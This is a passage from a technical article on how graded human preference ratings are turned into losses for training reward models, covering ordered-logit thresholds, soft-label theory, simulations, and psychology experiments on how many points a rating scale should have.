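Even the most likely grade has a probability of only about a quarter, because the error has a standard deviation of 1.8 and the intervals are 1 wide. The model gives each pair a single d, so e includes not only rater noise but everything that makes two people's grades of that pair differ, such as Chloe's change of mind and Eva's taste for short answers.

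Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model, so the developer doesn't have to choose them. They can be unevenly spaced, for example if raters need a much bigger difference to move from "better" to "much better" than from "slightly better" to "better". *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses the same construction outside language modelling, for a person who expresses the strength of a preference as a number of cards.

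Afsharrad and colleagues also test an all-threshold loss, which adds up a separate penalty for each threshold:

all-threshold loss = sum of −log sigmoid(d − t) over thresholds below the grade's interval, plus sum of −log sigmoid(t − d) over thresholds above it

The interval's lower edge counts as a threshold below it, and its upper edge as a threshold above it. If the rater said "A much better" and the model's difference is −1, that difference is on the wrong side of four thresholds, and the loss adds a large penalty for each. The ordered logit also penalises larger errors more, but through a single probability.

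### Why the thresholds need a penalty

Learned thresholds create a problem because the size of the random error is fixed. If training multiplies every reward and every threshold by 10, all the pairs stay in the same intervals, but the error becomes ten times smaller relative to the rewards and thresholds. The model then gives almost no probability to a rater choosing the wrong grade.

Multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same factor above 1 lowers the loss for a pair that is already in the correct interval. For the pair with a difference of 1 and the grade "slightly better", doubling them raises the probability of that grade from 0.245 to 0.462, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 0.987. The loss falls from 1.41 to 0.77 and 0.01 respectively, although the model ranks responses exactly as before. Scaling up can raise the loss only for pairs in the wrong interval. If the rater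 had said "better", multiplying by 10 would have raised the loss from 1.63 to 5.0.

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training pair in its correct interval, scaling up its rewards and thresholds together always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. The plain Bradley-Terry loss has the same weakness when a model ranks every training pair correctly. The models Afsharrad and colleagues trained don't fit every grade in the training data, but the thresholds still grew throughout training in a run without regularization.

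To remedy this, they add λ × (the sum of the squared thresholds) to the loss, where the developer chooses the weight λ. With a λ of 0.1, the thresholds settled in stages, with sudden jumps between stable phases. With a λ of 1, they settled much sooner. The researchers avoided checkpoints from the middle of a jump because the rewards were unreliable there.

The penalty constrains scores most directly for the inner grades. "Slightly better" has a threshold on each side, so once those thresholds are fixed, the loss has a minimum at a score difference between them. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its loss keeps falling as the difference grows, whatever λ is. In the experiments, the rewards still stayed within a few units. The choice of λ also affects the unit of reward, so a threshold of 2.5 may not mean the same thing in two runs with different λ.

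### When symmetric thresholds make sense

The six thresholds in the example are symmetric around 0, so only three numbers need to be learned. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this symmetry holds under the ordered logit if swapping the two responses only reverses the grade. This condition means that the chance of "A slightly better" at a difference of 1 must equal the chance of "B slightly better" at a difference of −1, and likewise for every other grade and difference.

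They suggest that psychological biases could break the symmetry, for example if people are more reluctant to endorse a response strongly than to criticise one strongly. It is hard to see how this could happen in a graded comparison, where rating A "much better" is also the strongest criticism a rater can make of B. A bias towards the response in one position, first or second, is a more plausible cause.

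*HelpSteer2-Preference* has a small imbalance of this kind, with Response 2 winning 41.6% of the pairs and Response 1 winning 36.5%. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case the difference is real and symmetric thresholds are fine. Or raters may favour the response they read last, in which case the thresholds should shift. Showing each pair in both orders to different raters would help distinguish these explanations. The symmetric ordered logit usually did better on benchmarks than the asymmetric one.

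### One pair through every loss

The table below applies each loss to a pair with a difference d of 1, first with A rated slightly better, then with A rated much better. The "push" is the rate at which the loss falls as d increases, so it measures how strongly training acts to widen the gap. The last column gives the value of d at which the push would reach zero if the pair always got the same grade.

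| Loss | Slightly better: loss | Slightly better: push | Much better: loss | Much better: push | Push stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.313 | 0.27 | Never |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 2.127 | 0.88 | Never |
| Weight of 1 or 3 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.940 | 0.81 | Never |
| Soft label of 0.75 or 0.95 | 0.563 | 0.02 | 0.363 | 0.22 | 1.10 or 2.94 |
| Rao-Kupper, α = log 3 | 0.744 | 0.52 | 0.744 | 0.52 | Never |
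| Ordered logit | 1.407 | 0.00 | 1.701 | 0.82 | 1.00 or never |
| All-threshold | 1.460 | 0.11 | 3.460 | 2.11 | 1.12 or never |

Comparing the sizes of the losses between rows makes little sense. The soft-label loss is lower for "much better" than for "slightly better", even though the push on the scores is stronger, because the 0.75 label for "slightly better" has some loss that no score can remove.

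Soft labels, the ordered logit and the all-threshold loss suit a developer who thinks "slightly better" should mean a small gap. At a difference of 1 they leave the gap almost unchanged, while the margin loss is still widening it. For "much better", the margin, scaled and ordered logit losses all push about equally hard.

### Does a loss need a model of the rater?

Afsharrad and colleagues object that the margin, scaled and soft-label losses do not model how people assign grades, and that developers pick the numbers in them by hand.

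A calculation supports the first objection in the case of the margin loss. In the ordered logit, the loss is minus the logarithm of a grade's probability, and the probabilities of all the grades add up to 1. If we read the margin loss the same way, a difference of 3 gives probabilities of 0.50 for "much better", 0.73 for "better" and 0.88 for "slightly better". These three already add up to 2.1, so they cannot be the probabilities of a rater choosing each grade.

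Still, the margin loss is closely related to the threshold model. If the margin m is the threshold for a grade, sigmoid(d − m) is the probability that the rater gives at least that grade. For the top grade, "at least" and "exactly" are the same, so the ordered logit's loss for that grade is a margin loss with a margin learned from data. For lower grades, the margin loss leaves out the upper threshold, so nothing stops the scores of a "slightly better" pair from drifting too far apart. The all-threshold loss is a sum of such margin terms, and Afsharrad and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't come from a specific probability model either.

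Liu and colleagues had already justified soft labels in 2024. They assume that the grades are unbiased, meaning that their numerical values average, across the population, to the share of people who prefer A. This assumption is weaker than the ordered logit because it does not specify how any individual chooses a grade. It is still enough for learning that share, because the soft-label loss depends on a pair's grades only through their average.

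They also argue that reward modelling doesn't need a model of ties. Predicting a draw is useful in football, but a reward model only has to produce scores that follow people's preferences, and nobody uses its tie probability. They add that Rao and Kupper's model has an extra parameter to tune, and that a five-grade version would have three.

Afsharrad and colleagues' thresholds partly address this because they are learned from the training data. But the method still needs tuning. The researchers tried six values of λ and five learning rates for the thresholds, and the best λ depended on the model and the dataset.

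The disagreement may matter less for the final scores than for the theory. Suppose raters follow the ordered logit exactly, with the thresholds in the example, and a developer trains on soft labels of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 for the three grades in favour of A, 0.5 for a tie, and 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 for the matching grades in favour of B. The unbiasedness assumption is then false, and for true differences of 1, 2 and 3, the soft-label loss is lowest at 0.64, 1.27 and 1.87. The model learns the right order and nearly the right proportions, but the differences are about a third too small. The developer can mostly correct for this when setting the weight of the reward in later training. Other thresholds or labels could distort the differences less evenly.

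A more serious problem is that the ordered logit describes how one person grades one pair, but each *HelpSteer2-Preference* label averages several people's answers. Afsharrad and colleagues train and test on 9,125 pairs from this data, about 2,000 more than Wang and colleagues kept, and the extra pairs appear to be the ones with an overall preference of 0. These zeros come from averaging opposite choices, but the model treats them as "about equal or unsure".

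### The same numbers for every rater

Loss functions that use the strength of a preference normally apply one set of margins, weights, soft labels or thresholds to all raters. Afsharrad and colleagues present their thresholds as a description of how raters distinguish between grades, but their algorithm learns one set of thresholds for the whole dataset.

If all raters share one set of margins, weights or thresholds, the loss treats Dev's "much better" the same as Ana's. If Dev gives that grade to every pair, the margin loss requires a wide gap in reward each time, the scaled loss counts each of Dev's answers three times, and the ordered logit fits rewards that are far apart. Learning the thresholds helps if all raters avoid the top grade, because the top threshold can move down to match. Correcting for one rater who overuses the top grade and another who never uses it requires separate thresholds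 for each rater.

Shared thresholds also limit how well the ordered logit can represent a pair that divides raters. If half the raters call A much better and half call B much better, the best-fitting difference is 0. With the thresholds in the example, the model then predicts that only 15% of raters will choose either extreme and that "about equal" will be the most common answer.

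## Proofs and simulations on whether finer scales help

Liu and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) prove that finer grades help a reward model learn, provided that raters meet one condition. The proof is sound, but the condition is strict.

### Grades as estimates of a vote

The theorem treats each grade as a number between 0 and 1, as the soft-label loss does. The five levels in the paper's simulation are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, which we can read as "B much better", "B slightly better", a tie, "A slightly better" and "A much better". The theorem requires grades to be unbiased, meaning that their average equals the share of the population that prefers A. Liu and colleagues defend this condition with the "wisdom of the crowd", the idea that individual guesses can be far off and still average to the right answer.

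Suppose the whole population splits on the necklace pair as the five raters did, with 80% preferring response A. A binary label is then 1 for 80% of raters and 0 for the rest. The labels correctly average 0.8, but any single label is a poor estimate of that value, with a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

If raters can also call a tie, worth 0.5, the average is still 0.8 when 60% of them say 1 and 40% call a tie. The variance falls to 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, so one three-level label gives about as much information about the 80% as 2.7 binary labels. If the scale includes 0.8 and every rater chooses it, the variance is 0.

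In these examples raters use only the two levels on either side of the true share, and the variance is (share − lower level) × (upper level − share). The same formula gives the values for other pairs:

| Share preferring A | Two levels | Three levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.228 | 0.053 | 0.023 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.060 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.008 |

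Most of the improvement comes from adding the tie, and it is largest for pairs that split the population evenly.

The zero variance for five levels at 80% is a bit strange because it requires every rater to answer "A slightly better", including the 20% who prefer B. Raters who report their own preferences wouldn't do that. They could still satisfy the assumption if, say, 60% called A much better, 20% called A slightly better and 20% called B slightly better. The average would again be 0.8, but the variance would be 0.096, which is higher than in the three-level example but still well below the binary label's.

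No scale that meets the assumption has a higher variance than the binary one. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the variance of such a label is at most the share minus the share squared, which is the binary variance. This holds however erratic the raters are, as long as their errors average to zero.

### From variance to the theorem

The theorem is about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. Each training pair gets a coin flip, and its loss is added to a total on heads and subtracted on tails. The complexity is the largest total any model in the class can reach, divided by the number of pairs and averaged over all possible flips and labels. If it is high, some model in the class can match almost any pattern of flips, so a model's good fit to the training data is weak evidence that it will fit new data.

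The effect appears in a small example with two pairs that each split the population 80–20 and a class of only two reward models. One model scores A a point higher in both pairs, and the other scores B a point higher in both. The complexity is 0.25 with binary labels, 0.21 with the three-level labels above and 0.15 if every label is exactly 0.8.

We can see why binary labels are the worst case in four steps:

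1. The soft-label loss simplifies to log(1 + e^d) − label × d, where d is A's score minus B's. For any given d, it changes in a straight line with the label.
2. Anyone can turn a fine label into a binary one with the same average. For a label of 0.8, flip a weighted coin that gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. A binary label is therefore a fine label plus an extra coin flip.
3. Because of the straight line, the loss on the fine label equals the average loss after the extra flip.
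4. Picking a model after seeing the extra flip can only fit the noise better than picking it beforehand. The complexity with binary labels is therefore at least as high.

The same argument works for two scales that each have more than two levels, but only if the coarser label is a randomised version of the finer one. This is possible when the finer scale keeps the coarser scale's levels and adds more, and raters choose between neighbouring levels. The condition can fail when the finer scale lacks one of the coarser scale's levels. With levels of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, for example, a rater can't call a tie. On a pair that splits 50–50, the label's variance is at least 0.028, compared with zero for the three-level label. The six-grade scale in *HelpSteer2-Preference* also has no tie, so the theorem doesn't show that it beats a three-point scale that has one.

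With high probability, the difference between a model's loss on the training pairs and on new pairs is at most twice the complexity plus a term that shrinks as the data grows. The lower complexity in the theorem reduces this limit but doesn't guarantee a more accurate model. Complexity also usually shrinks with more data, so the advantage of fine labels should matter less to a developer with a million pairs than to one with ten thousand.

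### When raters avoid the ends of the scale

For binary labels, the assumption is true almost by definition. If the raters are a random sample and each picks the response they prefer, the average label is the share of people who prefer A. For finer scales, the assumption depends on how people use the grades, and it can easily be false.

Suppose raters dislike strong words, so everyone who prefers A calls it "slightly better" (0.8) and everyone who prefers B calls B "slightly better" (0.2). On the necklace pair, the average grade is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and adding more raters would not change this. The soft-label loss is lowest at a score difference of 0.75, but the true 80/20 split corresponds to 1.39. If the developer keeps only each rater's choice, the average returns to 0.8.

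The cautious grades may still be the better data when there are few of them, because they vary less. Their variance is 0.058, and the squared error from their wrong average adds 0.014. With up to seven raters, the average grade has a lower expected squared error as an estimate of 0.8 than the average of the same number of binary choices. With eight or more, the binary average has the lower error. Most projects collect far fewer than eight labels per pair, but a reward model also learns from other pairs with similar responses, so it can in effect average over hundreds of labels. With that many labels, the raters' shared caution adds more error than the noise does.

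This kind of distortion preserves the order of the pairs. The average grade is 0.2 + 0.6 × the true share, so it rises with the share and stays on the correct side of 0.5. If all raters share the habit and it never reverses the order, a developer who only wants to know which pairs have the clearest winners can still find them from the average grades.

Cautious grades don't preserve the sizes of the score differences, and the distortion is more than a change of units. Suppose 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 94% should prefer A to C, because the two score differences of 1.39 add up to 2.77. The cautious grades imply a difference of 0.75 for each of the first two pairs, which add up to 1.50, but a difference of only 1.18 between A and C. No set of scores fits all three differences, so the reward model can only fit them approximately.

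If raters differ in this habit, the model can even get the order wrong. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to C and 80% prefer B to C. Cautious raters judge the first pair, and their ratings average 0.74, which gives a score difference of 1.05. Raters like Dev, who use only the top and bottom grades, judge the second pair, and their ratings average 0.8, which gives a difference of 1.39, so the model scores B above A.

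The habit can also depend on the kind of difference. In the typo example, if 98% of people prefer the clean answer but call it only slightly better, the average grade is 0.79. If 85% call one side of a political question much better and 15% say the same of the other side, the average is 0.85. The political pair gets the larger score difference although fewer people agree on it. A developer may want this if the goal is to learn how strongly people feel, but then the average grade no longer estimates the share of people who prefer a response, and the theorem doesn't apply.

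### Asking raters to predict the vote

Liu and colleagues' guideline, under which a rater who chooses "slightly better" is predicting a 75% vote, makes the most sense against this background. The wisdom of the crowd works when everyone estimates the same quantity, such as the weight of an ox. Raters do this when they predict the vote, but not when they report their own taste.

However, even raters who predict perfectly can break the assumption by rounding. Suppose every rater knows that 90% of people prefer A, and the closest grades stand for 75% and 100%. They all pick 100%, the nearer grade, so the average is 100%. The average would be 90% only if 60% of the raters picked the higher grade and 40% picked the lower one.

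Some disagreement between raters helps here. If their guesses are spread evenly between 80% and 100%, 62.5% of them round up, the rest round down, and the average grade is 0.91. But this works only if the guesses are centred on the truth. If people tend to overestimate how many others share their taste, for example, the errors may not cancel, and the average can be too high or too low depending on who is in the majority.

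A clear definition would at least stop one rater from using "slightly better" for a 55–45 split and another for a 95–5 split. Neither the proof nor the simulation shows whether people can estimate such shares for chatbot answers, which would have to be tested with real raters.

### A simulation that satisfies the assumption

To measure how much finer labels help, Liu and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the population. Its scores for two responses give a probability that the first is better, and they treated this as the true share of the population that prefers the first. They drew labels with two, three or five levels from that probability and trained small reward models on them. For comparison, they also trained on the exact probability.

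They tested the results on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. A small Llama model reached the following pair accuracies:

| Training labels | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% |
| Three levels | 80.2% |
| Five levels | 81.0% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% |

Adding a third level gave two thirds of the gain from replacing binary labels with exact probabilities. Adding the tie also made the largest difference in the variances above. Going from three levels to five added only 0.8 points, and I wouldn't read much into a difference of that size.

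 Retraining with a different random seed could plausibly move the result by as much.

The differences between label types were small on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model from Google's Gemma family, and conclude that finer labels help on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

These simulated raters satisfy the assumption because the researchers drew the labels so that their average equals the true probability. None of the raters avoids the extremes, misreads the guidelines or uses the scale differently from the others. The simulation can show how much a reward model gains if the assumption is true, but not whether it is true of people.

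The setup is also a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. An exact probability gives the small model more of what the large model has learned than a single win or loss does, so the imitation improves, as expected. Human raters have no such number to pass on that already equals the population's vote.

The size of the gain depends on how noisy the binary labels are, which the researchers control. They divided score differences by a temperature of 20/3, or about 6.7, before turning them into probabilities. A difference of 4 would normally imply a 98% preference, but after this step it implies only 65%, so the binary label favors the less popular response 35% of the time instead of 2%. This much noise isn't unrealistic, since human raters also disagree a lot. Two people judging a pair that splits raters 80–20 agree 68% of the time, close to the 72% that Stiennon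 and colleagues found for summaries. But a finer scale would help less in a simulation with cleaner preferences.

In a separate experiment, adding a certain proportion of tied pairs to the training data improved the reward model. This may be because a binary label has the highest variance when preferences split 50–50, whereas a tie label of 0.5 is exact. Ties can't replace pairs with a winner, though, because a model that gives every response the same score would fit every tie perfectly. The result applies to ties that reflect a true 50–50 split, but in real data a tie may instead come from a rater who didn't read the responses carefully.

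### Why more points sometimes hurt in simulations

Developers can always merge the points of a fine scale to get a coarser one. If raters are no less accurate on a six-point scale than on a two-point scale, and one of the six-point thresholds sits where the two-point threshold would, the six-point ratings contain all the information in the two-point ratings. Kagrecha and colleagues merge points to compare scales without collecting separate two-point or five-point answers. This assumes that people would answer a shorter scale just as the merged answers predict.

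Some simulations nevertheless find that scales with more points give worse results, even when raters never make mistakes. If the finer scale keeps all of the coarser scale's thresholds, merging its points recovers the coarser ratings, so missing information can't be the reason. The cause must then be the training method or the choice of items to rate.

The best examples come from simulated robots. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on ratings of short clips of a robot's movements. A program produced the ratings, without noise, by comparing each clip's true total reward with evenly spaced thresholds. More rating classes improved results on Walker, a walking task, with 1,000 ratings, but worsened them on Quadruped, a four-legged robot, with 2,000. White and colleagues suspected that the even spacing of the thresholds caused the worse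 results.

Some of the same researchers returned to the question in a preliminary study. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, again used noiseless ratings and varied several training settings. One of them, k, controls how sharply the loss separates the rating classes. The table gives the average reward with two classes and with six, using the original loss:

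| k | Walker, 2 and 6 classes | Quadruped, 2 and 6 classes | Cheetah, 2 and 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 889 and 915 | 133 and 228 | 444 and 403 |
| 0.5 | 891 and 916 | 178 and 370 | 372 and 453 |
| 1 | 923 and 931 | 149 and 478 | 481 and 413 |
| 5 | 873 and 914 | 248 and 474 | 455 and 324 |
| 10 | 839 and 912 | 197 and 381 | 427 and 420 |

On Quadruped, six classes now do better than two at every setting, the opposite of the earlier pattern, although the six-class averages have error margins of more than 100 points. On Cheetah, a running task, two classes do better at four of the five settings, but six do better when k is 0.5. The best threshold positions on Cheetah also differ between two and six classes. Someone who tested only one setting could therefore mistake an effect of k for an effect of the scale.

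Rose and colleagues blame unbalanced classes for the cases where more classes hurt. The program rates clips early in training, when the robot moves almost at random and few clips are any good. These clips fall very unevenly into six classes, so the model gets hardly any examples of the top grades. The same could happen with chatbots if nearly all the responses raters see deserve a 3 or a 4.

A different loss removes most of the problem. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, take one clip from each rating class, rank the clips by predicted reward, and penalise the squared gap between each clip's rank and its rating. The older loss pulls all the clips in a class towards its middle, even if some are much better than others, whereas the new one only requires the classes to be in the right order. When a robot arm had to reach for a target,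 the older method's results depended heavily on the number of classes, while the new method's hardly changed.

Kharyal and colleagues also prove that, if ratings are free of noise, their loss accepts exactly those reward functions that put every higher-rated clip above every lower-rated one. Another way to measure what a finer scale adds is therefore to count the pairs of clips whose order it fixes. 100 clips form 4,950 pairs. Dividing the clips into two equal classes fixes the order of 2,500 pairs, five classes fix 4,000, and ten classes fix 4,500. Going from five classes to ten therefore adds a third as many pairs as going from two to five, and only if the raters get the extra distinctions right.

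Coarser rewards can also make later training more stable. *CoRPO* (2025) trains a language model by reinforcement learning and compares rewards of −2, −1, 1 and 2 with rewards on a scale from 0 to 10. On tasks like those in training, the coarser scale raised the average score over 16 attempts from 0.37 to 0.56 but lowered the best score of the 16 from 0.85 to 0.83. The paper's explanation is that small amounts of partial credit produce a weak learning signal. However, the two scales differ in range as well as number of points, and the experiment concerns the rewards used to train the language model, not human ratings used to train a reward model.

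### The noise that simulations assume

Real raters make mistakes, and several simulations add noise to account for this. But they mostly test noise separately from the number of scale points, and the type of noise used can favour one scale over another.

An early example is Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*. They improved translation systems using BLEU, an automatic score for how closely a translation matches a human one, in place of human ratings. They then distorted the score in three ways:

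- Rounding to between 2 and 11 levels had no effect on the improvement as long as at least six levels remained. Below that, the improvement shrank steadily, but even two levels gave a gain of at least one BLEU point.
- Random noise did the most damage. When it matched the variation in 7,200 sentences that crowdworkers had rated, the improvement fell by about 30%.
- A harsh or generous bias usually cost less than 10%, though extreme harshness cost up to 35%.

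Based on these numbers, a developer with a six-point scale should try to reduce noise before adding more points. But Nguyen and colleagues tested granularity by rounding an otherwise exact score, so they didn't account for the possibility that people might rate less accurately when they have more options.

It also leaves out a way noise can help a coarse scale. Suppose two responses have qualities of 0.6 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raters give a thumbs up to anything above 0.5. Without noise, both responses get a thumbs up from everyone, and adding more raters doesn't reveal the difference. If each rater's perception varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 63% approve of the first response and 91% of the second, so the average shows which is better. Simulations with noiseless ratings can therefore exaggerate what a coarse scale loses when many people rate each response.

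Kharyal and colleagues use a different kind of noise, moving a share of the ratings to a neighbouring class. Their method with 80% of ratings moved did about as well as the older method with 10% moved. They sensibly kept the scale fixed in this test, because moving a rating by one class reverses it on a two-point scale but shifts it by only a ninth of the range on a ten-point scale. A simulation that combined this noise with different scales would therefore be biased towards the finer ones.

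For comparisons, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, varied the granularity by changing the reward difference below which a simulated rater calls a tie. Their method sorts robot clips into a ranked list, which has more distinct levels when there are fewer ties. Performance improved as the threshold got smaller. In a separate test, they reversed up to 30% of the preferences at random, and their method handled these errors better than one that used independent pairs.

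Reversing preferences at random makes errors as likely in obvious comparisons as in close ones. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, instead add noise to the underlying reward, so most mistakes occur between clips of similar quality. They don't vary the number of scale points, but their noise better matches the threshold model of a rater. It also suggests a problem with the result from Choi and colleagues, because with a smaller tie zone, raters have to decide the close cases in which they are most likely to be wrong.

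A finer scale can lose its advantage if it makes ratings noisier. In the example with qualities of 0.6 and 0.9, a rater using a continuous slider sees a gap of 0.3 against noise of 0.3, a ratio of 1. With thumbs up or down, the gap in approval is 0.28 and the typical spread of a single vote is 0.40, a ratio of 0.70. The slider therefore separates these two responses better if the noise is the same for both scales, but worse if using it raises the noise above 0.43, an increase of about 43%. The break-even point would be different for other responses and thresholds, and measuring how much noise extra points add requires experiments on people.

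## Experiments on how people use rating scales

Psychologists have argued for about a century over how many points a rating scale should have. One recommended seven in 1924, and recommendations in later studies ranged from two to more than twenty. Experiments can measure how much noise the extra points add to people's ratings.

### From 2 points to 101

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, to rate a store or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service, such as promptness, eleven times, once on each scale from 2 to 11 points and once on a scale from 0 to 100, in random order. They also gave the place an overall rating. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the whole questionnaire again.

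The table shows the correlation between the first and second set of answers (retest reliability), the correlation with the overall rating (validity), and the scores out of 100 that respondents gave the scales.

| Points | Retest reliability | Validity | Easy to use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 79 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 81 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 84 | 64 |
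| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 81 | 73 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 77 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 74 | 79 |

Reliability levels off at around seven scale points and falls slightly beyond ten. Assuming people's opinions didn't change between sessions, noise made up 6% of the variation in ratings on the nine-point scale and 10% on the 101-point scale. On that assumption, a typical error was about a third larger on the 101-point scale, relative to the real differences between respondents. The 101-point scale was still slightly more reliable than the two-point scale. Its lower reliability compared with the nine-point scale may be partly due to its format, because respondents wrote down a number instead of circling one.

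Preston and Colman favour scales with 7, 9 or 10 points and think the popularity of five-point scales is less justified. Their case against two, three and four points is fairly good, but their case against five is weak, because the five-point scale's retest reliability did not differ significantly from that of any longer scale and none of the differences in validity were significant.

A rater's harshness, which a developer doesn't want in the ratings, also raises both correlations. A harsh rater like Ben would mark a restaurant down in both sessions and in the overall rating. High reliability here means that people repeat their own ratings, but one person's 4 may still not equal another's.

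### Judging whether politicians told the truth

*Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) describes a study closer to grading chatbot answers. US workers on Mechanical Turk judged 180 statements by American and Australian politicians, using a search engine to find evidence and submitting a link to support each judgment. Ten people judged each statement on a three-point scale, ten others on a six-point scale, and ten more with a slider from 0 to 100. Each worker used only one scale, so no one could copy an answer from one scale to another.

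Among workers who passed the quality checks, averaged ratings on all three scales matched the verdicts of professional fact-checkers about equally well. But the slider had the most failures. Of the workers who didn't abandon the task, 26% failed the checks on the three-point scale, 30% on the six-point scale and 47% on the slider. This happened even though one of the checks was easier to pass by luck on the slider. That check required a lower rating for an obviously false statement than for an obviously true one, and someone clicking at random would pass it about half the time on the slider but only a third of the time on the three-point scale, where ties are common.

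Average scores on different scales correlated only weakly, at about 0.35 to 0.6. Roitero and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people judge the same statement differently on different scales, but noise could also explain it. Workers using the same scale barely agreed, with an agreement statistic of around 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we treat that as the correlation between two workers, the averages of two groups of ten should correlate at 10 × 0.1 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.53, even if both groups use the same scale.

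Researchers draw different conclusions about scale length. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compares scales and concludes that coarse ones, such as those with three levels, suit crowdsourced judgments of truthfulness better. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which ratings on a 100-level scale agreed slightly better with experts' ratings than those on a scale where workers could write any positive number. Both could be right, since the earlier experiment did not include a short scale. In the data from Roitero and colleagues, the advantage of short scales is less wasted work rather than more accurate averages.

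### What rounding does to a forecast

Forecasting provides good evidence that people can make fine distinctions. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The volunteers gave numerical probabilities. The researchers divided the range from 0 to 100% into equal bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin, and measured how much the average squared error grew.

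| Forecasters | 7 bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Trained groups | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| "Superforecasters", the top 2% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The figures for superforecasters are so large partly because their errors were tiny to begin with. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. With two bins the forecast becomes 25% and the error becomes 0.0625, over 150 times as large.

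Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person needed for rounding to do no detectable harm. The average superforecaster needed 11.3. Volunteers who received an hour of randomly assigned training needed about 0.7 more bins than others. Numeracy and education made no detectable difference. This gives developers a modest reason to train raters instead of selecting them by their degrees.

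But the researchers rounded the forecasts afterwards, so the results don't show whether a shorter scale would reduce effort or noise. Forecasts can also eventually be checked against what happened, while no later event will show whether a response was "slightly better" or "much better". Untrained individuals are probably the closest match for crowdworkers, and rounding their forecasts to seven bins made them almost no less accurate.

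### Comparing instead of scoring

An older set of experiments suggests that people who answer in a simpler format can do better than their converted fine-scale answers would predict.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Mechanical Turk with 100 people each. They randomly assigned each person either to give a number for every item or to say which item in each pair had the higher number. To make the errors comparable, they turned the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error. For the two tasks with no right answer, "error" is the rate at which people disagreed with one another.

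| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines (no right answer) | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Rating the relevance of search results (no right answer) | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
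| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |

Comparing items gave fewer errors and took less time than scoring them in every task. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two items by first scoring each one, so converting scores into comparisons doesn't recover what people would have said if asked to compare directly. Part of the time saved has a simpler explanation, which is that a person who compares enters one answer for every two items.

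The gap was small for taglines and search results, the two tasks that most resemble grading a chatbot. It was largest for distances, where a person may know which of two pairs of cities is further apart without knowing the mileage. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalyses the data and finds the clearest statistical difference between the two kinds of answers in the more subjective tasks. The difference was not necessarily larger in those tasks, because the test also depends on the number of answers, which varied by task.

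A score can still be worth more than a comparison because it carries more information. Shah and colleagues prove that, under standard models of noise, as data accumulates, the error shrinks at the same rate for both methods, so the choice depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers before paying for the rest. This advice is hard to follow for chatbot responses because many of them have no known answer.

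In best-worst scaling, a rater sees four items and picks the highest and the lowest, which settles the order of five of the six possible pairs. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared it with a nine-point scale by having crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Each method used the same number of annotations, about 64,000. They randomly split each method's annotations into halves, scored the terms from each half separately, and correlated the two rankings.

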